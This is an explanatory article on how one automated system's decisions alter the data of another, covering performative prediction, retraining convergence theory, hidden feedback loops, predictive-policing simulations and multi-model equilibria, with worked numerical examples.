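# How errors spread when one AI system's decisions become another's real-world data

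## How one AI system's decision becomes another system's data

Automated systems that predict or decide usually change something in the world, such as a price, an order, a treatment, or an entry in a record. Other automated systems measure the same world and use the measurements as data. A mistake in one system can therefore turn up in another, even when the two have different owners and no engineer connected them. The *upstream system* makes the decision that changes the world, and the *downstream system* is the separate one that later reads the change as data.

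Economists and sociologists worried about a closely related problem from the 1920s on, and software engineers encountered it again in the 2010s. Since 2020 machine-learning researchers have studied it as *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data or outcomes it is meant to predict. Much of this work concerns a single forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcomes it predicts. Chains of separate systems are harder to deal with in practice because the people who run the downstream system may not know that the upstream one exists.

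### A kidney alert and a mortality score

In a hypothetical hospital, one model estimates every few hours the chance that a patient will develop acute kidney injury (an abrupt loss of kidney function) within 48 hours. When the estimate crosses a threshold, staff receive an alert, give the patient intravenous fluid and stop any drugs that strain the kidneys. The treatment changes the patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove and laboratories routinely measure. That night, a second model from a different vendor uses the creatinine value, among others, to estimate the patient's risk of dying. Its developers trained it on records from before the hospital had kidney alerts.

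The chain has four links (prediction, treatment, laboratory value, reading), and each can go wrong in its own way.

The prediction can be wrong, and false alarms are common in such models. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. One of them tested its model at five other Chinese hospitals, where 99.6% of the all-clears were right but only 24.1% of the warnings were. Staff who acted on every warning would treat about three patients who would not have developed kidney injury for each one who would.

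Treatment can have unexpected effects, as when fluid that helps one patient overloads another's lungs. There is little evidence on how acting on alerts affects patients. Bakhit and colleagues cite a multicentre randomised trial of alerts triggered by creatinine itself, which found no overall benefit and possible harm in some hospitals. None of their 13 studies tested whether acting on an early warning changes patient outcomes.

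A creatinine reading can be misleading even when the laboratory's analyser is working correctly. Creatinine can take 24 to 48 hours to rise after the kidneys begin to filter less, so a normal value today may reflect yesterday's kidney function. Intravenous fluid also dilutes the blood, which can lower the reading even if the kidneys have not improved.

In the last step, the mortality model uses the creatinine result to score the patient. In its training records, most normal creatinine results came from patients whose kidneys nobody was worried about. Now normal results also come from patients whom staff have just treated for a suspected kidney injury, and the model scores both groups alike.

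The mortality model can misjudge the patient even if the alert was right, the fluid helped and the laboratory measured exactly, because the laboratory result no longer means what it meant in the training data. A *passed-on error* is therefore any downstream error caused by an upstream system's decision, whether or not that decision was a mistake. The chain can also stop early if a nurse ignores the alert or a doctor overrules the score. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarised a simulation on intensive-care data that gives some support to the idea that hospital models can interfere with one another.

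### Four distinctions

The kidney model affects the mortality model's data *through the world*. Its decision influences the patient's creatinine level by way of a nurse, a drip, the patient's kidneys and a blood sample, and no file records that an algorithm influenced the result. If the hospital's engineers had instead given the mortality model the kidney model's risk score as an input, the data would have passed *directly* from one system to the other, and a search of the code would reveal the connection.

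It also matters whether the downstream system uses the data to act or to train. If the mortality model scores a patient wrongly because of tonight's creatinine, the error affects one patient, and tomorrow's blood test may correct it. *Retraining* means fitting a model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. If the hospital retrains the mortality model on a year of records that include alerted and treated patients, the altered meaning of creatinine becomes part of the model and affects its scores for people who never had an alert. Retraining may even fix the original fault for a while, since the new version learns what creatinine means under the current alerts. But the model then depends on the alerts staying the same, and a change to their threshold can make its scores wrong again.

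The case so far is a *one-way chain*, in which upstream decisions affect downstream systems but nothing returns upstream. One extra hospital policy would turn it into a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions eventually affect its own later inputs or training data. If staff moved patients with high mortality scores to intensive care, where nurses draw blood more often, the extra creatinine readings would become inputs to the kidney model, whose alerts helped to produce those scores. An error in a one-way chain may grow at some link but passes through each system only once, whereas in a loop it returns to systems it has already passed through. A loop can also involve one system alone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of this literature, gives the example of a lender whose future training data cover only the loans that its earlier model led it to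 approve.

Two models can both be wrong about the same patient without either having affected the other. If both vendors trained on records in which doctors had under-diagnosed kidney disease in older women, both models will underestimate the risk for such a patient. This is a *shared error*, the same mistake made by several systems because of a common cause. From the records alone, it can look identical to an error passed from one model to another. Switching off the kidney alerts distinguishes them, because only a passed-on error then disappears from new patients' scores.

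### Predictions that change what they predict

A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps bring about the outcome it forecasts, while a *self-defeating* one (many authors write "self-negating") helps prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Hardt (2026) observes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that people click on what a recommendation model ranks highly, and that drivers jam the route that a traffic service recommended.

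When the kidney alert works, the injury never happens, so a correct warning looks just like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that this kind of effect made it impossible to forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument, any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that would change the outcome. Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general, but not predictions about nature.

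Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) gave the phenomenon the name it still has in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is failing, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but did not discuss it further.

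Merton's essay is most relevant to machine learning for its account of how a false belief can produce its own evidence. After a rumour of insolvency causes a bank to collapse, whoever spread the rumour can point to the collapse as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error", and his main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with little work except strikebreaking, which the unionists then took as confirmation. Their observations could be accurate and their conclusion still false. The same can happen with a model trained on outcomes that an earlier decision produced. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers.

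In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a public forecast could in principle be right other than by luck, even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished *private* predictions, which nobody hears and which therefore change nothing, from *public* ones. In an invented election, for example, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so her share drops by 0.4 points for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a forecaster publishes the privately correct 60%, she gets only 56%, but a published forecast of about 57.1% turns out to be correct.

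Let R(p) be the result that follows when a forecaster publishes p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A public forecast p is correct if R(p) = p. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, since no result lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, since no result lies above 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive.

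This proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who argued that the assumption of smooth, continuous reactions misdescribes social life and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies.

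A small change in a forecast can make the outcome jump. Suppose voters care only about who is ahead, so a candidate gets 45% of the vote if the forecast puts her at 50% or more, and 55% if it puts her lower. No single published forecast can then come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses randomized forecasts instead, and proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find ones that match outcomes on average, even when outcomes jump. In the example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 50% and 49.9%. The average result would be 50%, almost exactly the average forecast, but the forecasts would not help distinguish a 45% result from a 55% one. Perdomo makes this point in general, showing that predictions can pass demanding tests of this sort and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

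### Hidden loops and undeclared consumers

The older economic debate was about one central forecast of one aggregate quantity. A deployed model makes separate predictions about individual people or items, and other programs can use its outputs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how this affects the engineers who maintain such models. "Technical debt" is a programmers' metaphor for the extra work that doing something quickly now creates later.

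A *hidden feedback loop* arises when two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world. On a web page, one system may choose which products to show and another which reviews to print beside them. If the product system improves, visitors click differently on the reviews, which changes the data that the review system learns from. Changes to the review system then affect the product system in the same way. The two systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms, each with its own stock-market model, where a bug in one model alters the buying and bidding of the other. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper does not measure either effect. Sculley and colleagues contrast these loops with direct ones, in which a model influences the selection of its own training data. For direct loops, at least, they suggest remedies, such as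 adding some randomness to the model's choices or shielding part of the data from its influence.

An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output as its input without the knowledge of the model's owners. This can easily happen when a model writes its predictions to a log and an engineer on another team, short of time, builds a system that reads them. Any change to the model, even an improvement, can then break a system its owners don't know about. For example, if the model's scores have always run too high, the consuming system has probably adjusted to that, and an unannounced correction will cause errors in it. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service agreements to prevent undeclared use.

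Neither idea quite fits the invented hospital. The mortality model is not an undeclared consumer, because it never reads the kidney model's output, and restricting access to that output would not reveal the link between them. There is also no loop, because nothing returns to the kidney model. The influence runs one way, through the world, and is harder to notice than a shared log file or a model whose own behaviour begins to drift.

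### A hard case: the weather forecast

Suppose a weather model predicts strong wind for tomorrow. Electricity traders expect plenty of cheap power from wind turbines, so tomorrow's price falls. A separate system then uses that price to schedule charging for a bank of batteries. The forecast has affected the price but not the wind. Has it started a chain of the kind defined above?

Someone might object that a forecast isn't a decision, and that the traders made the decisions. But the kidney model also produced only a number, on which staff then acted. A definition that left out predictions because people stand between them and their effects would leave out most of the cases worth studying. A better test is to ask whether the downstream system's data would have been different if the upstream system's output had been different. For the price, the answer is yes. The forecast begins a one-way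 chain that runs through the traders to the batteries, and if the wind fails to arrive, the batteries' badly timed charging is a passed-on error. (If the trader is itself a program that takes in the forecast, that step is a direct handover, and the route through the world begins with the program's orders.)

A wind forecast does not change the wind, any more than astronomers change the path of Merton's comet, so a system that reads only wind speeds is not downstream of the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak list weather prediction among the fields where feedback loops are less common. The weather service can check yesterday's forecast against wind that the forecast did not affect. The battery operator has no such check on the price, because nobody observes the price that traders would have set without the forecast.

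So the same forecast starts a chain for one quantity but not for another, and the time span also matters. Perdomo notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather, so over decades even weather can be part of a chain.

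## When a model is retrained on outcomes it helped to cause

Suppose a bank retrains its credit model on last year's loans. When the old model rated an applicant as risky, the bank charged a higher interest rate, which made default more likely. The new model learns from defaults that the old one helped to cause, and once it is deployed, the interest rates based on its ratings help to cause more defaults.

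If the bank repeats this every year, its predictions may settle, swing back and forth, or grow until something else stops them. The theory is most complete for feedback loops like this one, which involve only one model.

### Stable models and optimal models

The standard framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, which describes which cases occur and how often. The developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss on that distribution, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error.

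In performative prediction, the distribution of data depends on the model. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults it would see if it used model θ to set interest rates. The framework assumes that the map stays fixed, so the same model would produce the same distribution in March and in September. The bank usually doesn't know the map and sees data only from the models it has deployed.

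The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Someone who retrains a model varies only the θ in the loss, so they hold the data from the current model fixed and look for the parameters that fit them best. A model is *performatively stable* if this search returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

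Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the published forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. The *feedback coefficient* b, which is how far the average outcome moves when the deployed prediction moves by one unit, is therefore 0.25. The stable forecast is about 76.7%, because publishing it makes the coin land heads 76.7% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.179. A forecast of 90% is ten points too high, because publishing it makes the coin land heads only 80% of the time. Yet its average squared error is 0.170, the lowest of any forecast, which makes it the optimum. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

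Most work on retraining aims for stability rather than optimality because stability is easier to check, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A developer can test whether a model is stable by deploying it, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether the parameters change, but to test whether it is optimal, they would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

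### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε × β / γ < 1

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. A higher β means a less smooth loss. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. The loss has to be shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at the best parameters, and a high γ means that the bowl has steep sides and a well-marked bottom.

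If two versions of a model have parameters that differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ, so the two versions differ by at most that much after retraining. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the difference, and ten rounds shrink it at least a thousandfold.

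Perdomo and colleagues also give a counterexample for each assumption, showing that retraining can fail to converge without it. In one, the loss is linear and so has no curvature (γ is zero), and the best parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. With fixed data, a lack of curvature would only slow training.

Sudden responses also break the condition, and they are common because people act on thresholds. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and direct help to those at risk. An abstract example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as an exaggerated, simplified version of such a school. The model outputs a single number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that a student will drop out. If the number is at least ½, the school helps and the student always stays (outcome 0); if it is below ½,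 the school does nothing and the student always drops out (outcome 1).

Suppose the first model predicts 0. The school does nothing, every student drops out, and retraining on those outcomes gives a model that predicts 1. The school then helps everyone, nobody drops out, and retraining gives 0 again. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each is as wrong as possible. No stable model exists, because retraining after any prediction below ½ gives 1, and retraining after any other prediction gives 0. There is an optimal model, though, which always predicts ½ and has a squared error of ¼. The sensitivity ε has no finite value here, because a tiny change in the prediction across ½ changes every outcome by a whole unit.

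Even when retraining converges, the stable model may perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. Weak feedback therefore keeps them close, but stronger feedback allows a larger gap. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the convergence condition still holds.

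Retraining can settle on the forecast with the largest error. Suppose a coin is fair when the forecast is 50%, and b is 0.8, so each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.8 points. Retraining from any starting forecast converges on 50%, where the average squared error is 0.25, the highest for any forecast. A forecast of 100% would make the coin land heads 90% of the time, for an error of 0.10, and a forecast of 0% would have the same error.

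### What the predictions do from round to round

Hardt tracks the predictions themselves, using squared loss. For example, a video platform might predict how many minutes a visitor will watch each video and display videos with high predictions more prominently. Hardt assumes that the average watching time is s + b f, where f is the deployed prediction and b is how strongly it affects watching time. The *stable signal*, s, is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality.

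Retraining looks for the new prediction a that minimises the average of (a − Y)² + d a². Here Y is the watching time and d is a *regularization* penalty, zero or more, which pulls predictions towards zero. Let m = s + b f(t) be the average watching time under the current model. The average of (a − Y)² equals (a − m)² plus a constant, so the derivative of the whole expression is 2(a − m) + 2da. Setting this to zero gives a = m/(1 + d), or

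f(t+1) = (s + b f(t)) / (1 + d)

For a video with s = 9, b = 0.5, no penalty and a first prediction of 10, the next predictions are 14, 16, 17 and 17.5, approaching 18. Each round halves the remaining distance. A prediction of 18 leads to another prediction of 18, because 9 + 0.5 × 18 = 18. If b is negative, as with a traffic forecast that sends drivers elsewhere, the predictions alternate above and below the value they approach. With b = −0.5, they run 10, 4, 7, 5.5, 6.25, approaching 6.

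When b is 1, each round adds 9 to the prediction and no stable model exists. When b is 1.5, the predictions run 10, 24, 45, 76.5 and keep growing. Retraining from −18 would still give −18, but from any other start the predictions move away from it. In general, each round multiplies the distance from the stable value by b/(1 + d), so unless it starts at that value, retraining converges exactly when b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. This agrees with the general condition, because for squared loss on a single number ε is the absolute value of b, and the penalty multiplies the loss's curvature by 1 + d.

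A large enough penalty therefore restores convergence. With b = 1.5 and d = 2, the predictions go 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and approach 6. But when the model predicts 6 minutes, visitors watch for 9 + 1.5 × 6 = 18 minutes. The predictions settle too low by a factor of 1 + d, here 3, and anyone who compared them with actual watching times would notice.

The predictions are still in the right order. A video with s = 3 settles at 2, which is a third of the other video's 6, and its stable signal is also a third of the other's. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. A platform that needs only the ranking can replace the penalty with a step that rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, which works for any positive b. In Hardt's illustration, display rank accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, and retraining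 still ends up ranking by quality. This may take many rounds, because Hardt's bound guarantees only that the misalignment shrinks by at least a tenth per round, which amounts to a tenfold reduction after 22 rounds.

The ranking result depends on b being the same for every video, which seems unlikely on a real platform. Hardt also works out the case where b varies, and each prediction then settles at its own value of s/(1 + d − b). Suppose a thriller has s = 9 and b = 0.5, while a documentary has s = 12 and b = 0.2 because its viewers care less about what the platform promotes. With no penalty they settle at 18 and 15, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. With d = 2 they settle at 3.6 and about 4.3, so the documentary correctly ranks higher. A heavier penalty helps because it makes the differences in b matter less.

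Hardt extends the recursion to yes-or-no outcomes, where it applies to log-odds, and to language models retrained partly on text they generated. Three successive models are enough to work out b, provided nothing else changes.

### Choosing among models at random

Regularization achieves convergence by changing the loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, leave the loss unchanged and let the developer deploy a mixture, a collection of models from which one is chosen at random for each use. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

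In the dropout example, the school could toss a coin for each student to choose between a model that predicts ½ and one that predicts 0.499. Half the students would get help and stay, and the other half would drop out. The best single prediction for an even mix of 0s and 1s is ½, with an error of ¼, and the mixture's error is almost the same. Retraining would therefore barely reduce the error, even though no single stable model exists.

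Farina and Perdomo show how to find such mixtures in general, using *no-regret algorithms*. In each round, such an algorithm chooses a model and then receives that round's data, which it can use to compute the loss any model would have had. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the single model with the lowest total loss over those rounds. "No regret" means that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This must hold for every possible sequence of data, even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the chosen model.

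The theorem is that if a developer runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models and chooses among them with equal probability, the mixture is stable up to an error of at most the regret divided by T. The proof is short:

1. People who react to a deployed model are a special case of an adversary who sees the model before choosing the data. The regret bound therefore applies even though the models influence the data.
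2. By that bound, no fixed model would have beaten the sequence of T models by more than the regret, on the data from those T rounds.
3. Apart from sampling noise that averages out, those data are what the mixture itself would produce. So no fixed model can beat the mixture on the mixture's own data by more than the average regret.

The argument works for any distribution map, including one that jumps as it does at the school's threshold, as long as losses are bounded. It also avoids the computational difficulty of finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that this is "PPAD-hard" once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even if the loss is well shaped and the data respond without jumps. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

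Retraining on only the latest batch of data is not a no-regret algorithm. In the dropout example, its loss is 1 in every round, while a constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of ¼, so its regret grows by ¾ each round. Retraining on *all* the data collected so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. With one outcome per round and a start at 0, the school's predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, and they converge to ½. The predictions settle here because the developers keep the old data. Gradient descent, the most common training method, is also a no-regret algorithm with suitable step sizes. The theorem extends to several learners and to populations that react to the whole history of models.

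Farina and Perdomo present the theorem as an explanation of why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That seems to overstate what the theorem shows. In the earlier video example, with s = 9 and b = 1.5, suppose predictions are capped at 100 minutes, since the theorem needs bounded losses. Retraining pushes the prediction up to the cap, where visitors watch for 159 minutes on average. Of all the permitted predictions, 100 is the closest to 159, so the model that predicts 100 meets the definition of stable, even though the loop has run away as far as the cap allows.

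### Loops that decide what is observed

In the cases so far, outcomes are observed for everything the model makes predictions about. Hardt's proof allows deployment to change how often each kind of video appears, but it requires every kind to keep appearing. Many systems don't meet that requirement. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and police officers discover crimes only where they patrol.

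Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Their test case was PredPol, which assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. According to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, PredPol became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. Crime records include both crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol, but only the discovered crimes depend directly on where the software sent the officers.

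The mathematical model is an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Ideally, each district's share of the balls would come to match its share of the crime. Ensign and colleagues make this easier to achieve by assuming that officers discover crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go.

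The shares still go wrong. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it started with one of each, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ, the patrols concentrate in the district with the higher rate. For example, if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100% with probability 1.

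This happens because the expected number of new red balls depends on A's crime rate multiplied by A's share of patrols, and the balls already in the urn determine that share. Both colours grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, so the colour with the higher rate eventually makes up nearly all the balls, however small the difference.

This can take a very long time. On average, the number of red balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. If the urn starts with 100 of each, B's share reaches 90% only after about three trillion recorded crimes. The process is faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system converged on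 sending all patrols to the first district, whose fair share was 56.7%.

The Oakland data also show that the records can be far from the truth before any software is involved. Ensign and colleagues compared the district with the most recorded incidents to one they picked at random. The records listed 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, but the estimated rates of drug incidents, which draw on public-health data, were 3.69 and 2.36 a day.

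Reports from residents limit the feedback loop because they come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. In the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, the first Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 78% if discovered crimes have 90% of the weight. The error is therefore small in a system that relies mostly on reports, at least if residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

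One correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If area A gets 90% of patrols and area B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in B. These multipliers are equal, so the records differ only by crime rate. Survey statisticians achieve the same thing by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

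The filter works on the data before they reach the software, so a police force could use it without access to the code. In simulations of PredPol, patrol shares swung wildly between runs without the filter but fluctuated around the right values with it. The filter wastes data. If two districts have equal crime rates and patrols are split 90–10 between them, it discards 82% of discovered crimes. It also can't help a district that gets no patrols. Ensign and colleagues add that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, which might keep their correction from working.

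There is little field evidence. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a human analyst on others, with the days assigned at random. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

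Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for some caution, but the trial's design matters more here. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes rather than crimes that police discovered, so the loop in the urn model was largely absent. Any slow drift in the city's records would have affected both treatment and control days.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later simulations that complicate the earlier findings. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using only victims' reports, and districts where victims report less got too few predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. Chapman and colleagues blamed the models instead of the data. But when they scattered crimes at random and removed the feedback, no hot spots formed, which suggests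 that the feedback loop caused them.

Semsar and colleagues also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime is highest. Both practices produced feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland studies. Runaway policing has so far been shown only in proofs and simulations, and in the Baltimore simulation it did not require machine learning.

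### What a stable model can still get wrong

Suppose retraining has converged, outcomes come in for every case, and the predictions match them. In the example with s = 9 and b = 0.5, the platform predicts 18 minutes and visitors watch for 18 minutes, but they would watch for 9 if the platform stopped promoting the video. Nobody can learn this from data gathered after the model has settled, because all of it was collected under the same prediction.

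A falling error rate is not reassuring either, because a model can appear to improve without learning anything more about what it predicts. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses systems whose predictions people follow closely, such as a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. It shows, mathematically and in experiments on synthetic data, that the measured errors can shrink towards zero as more of the model's own predictions enter the data.

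Trying a model out on a small group first may not expose the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who train a model on a sample of people who react to its predictions, then release it to a population that also reacts. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the resulting error can be and illustrate them with German records of job seekers, whose predicted risk of long unemployment can get them a place in a training programme. The more people the employment agency assigns to training, the looser these limits become, and the less sure it can be that patterns in its data hold for everyone else.

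Stability also doesn't guarantee good outcomes. Suppose 30% of a group of patients die with treatment and 95% die without it, and doctors withdraw treatment whenever the predicted risk of death reaches 80%. A model that predicts 30% is stable, because the doctors treat the patients and 30% of them die. A model that predicts 95% is also stable, because the doctors withdraw treatment and 95% die. Retraining would never move the hospital from one model to the other. Aiming for the performatively optimal model would favor the one that leads to more deaths. The model that predicts 95% has an average squared error of 0.0475, against 0.21 for the other, because deaths that are almost certain are easier to predict.

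## When several models change the same world

Several navigation apps may forecast the travel time on the same road. Drivers compare the forecasts to choose their routes, so the travel times each app records and later trains on depend on all the apps' forecasts. When one app retrains, its new forecasts change the other apps' data, and when those apps retrain, they change the first app's data. Forecasts that were stable while the other apps' models stayed fixed may therefore become unstable once those apps retrain.

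### Two kinds of equilibrium

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-model framework to any number of operators. Its distribution map takes all the deployed models as input and gives the data that each operator will see. Operators may all see the same data, as with travel times, or different data, as with university admissions. Each university receives its own pool of applications, but students write those applications with several universities' admission rules in mind.

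A set of models is a *performatively stable equilibrium* if none of them would change when every operator retrains on the data the set produces. It is a *Nash equilibrium* if no operator could lower its loss by deploying a different model while the others kept theirs. The two usually differ, as stable and optimal models do with only one operator.

Narang and colleagues use two ride-hailing firms as an example, and invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Each firm would sell 70 rides an hour if both charged nothing. It loses one ride for every dollar on its own price and gains half a ride for every dollar on its rival's. Its score is its revenue minus the square of its price, which discourages extreme prices. If a firm takes demand as given, its best price in dollars is half its number of rides. Retraining then settles at a price of $28, with 56 rides and a score of 784 for each firm.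 Either firm could raise its score to 882 by cutting its price to $21 while the other stayed at $28. The Nash equilibrium is a price of $20, with 60 rides and a score of 800 for each firm. Both firms score higher at the Nash equilibrium in this example, but Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare in general.

Retraining is much easier than looking for a Nash equilibrium. An operator whose loss depends only on its own model and data, which is the usual case, can retrain without knowing that the others exist. To find a Nash equilibrium, it also has to learn how its model changes its data. It can learn this by making small random changes to the model and observing the loss, but that takes a great many rounds, and the known guarantees hold only under restrictive conditions.

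Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if the operators' influence is weak enough. Specifically, the squares of the operators' εβ/γ ratios must add up to less than 1. This is the ratio from the single-model theory, except that ε now measures how strongly an operator's data respond to everyone's models. If every operator has a ratio of 0.3, the condition holds for at most 11 operators. Retraining may still converge when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

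### How much influence one outcome can absorb

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show what can happen when the combined influence is strong. In their model, several learners predict one shared outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting the same price. Each learner predicts with a weighted sum of the same features, for instance two economic indicators, and its weights are never negative and add up to 1. The outcome is

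y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − λ₂θ² − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise

Here x stands for the features, θ⁰ for the weights those features would have if nobody made predictions, and θⁱ for the weights in learner i's model. λᵢ is that learner's influence, which for a hedge fund could reflect its capital. The minus signs make the predictions self-defeating, because the more weight the learners put on an indicator, the less the outcome follows it. The *collective influence* L is the sum of the λs.

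In each round, the learners take one step of *exponentiated gradient descent* instead of retraining fully. The step multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how much changing that weight would reduce the error, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets the step size.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed set of influences, the learners converge to the stable equilibrium if their learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions hold. In this model, the stable equilibrium also has the lowest possible total loss. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system can be chaotic once the learners' collective influence is large enough. The proof of chaos covers models with two features that are not too strongly correlated and learners that share a learning rate.

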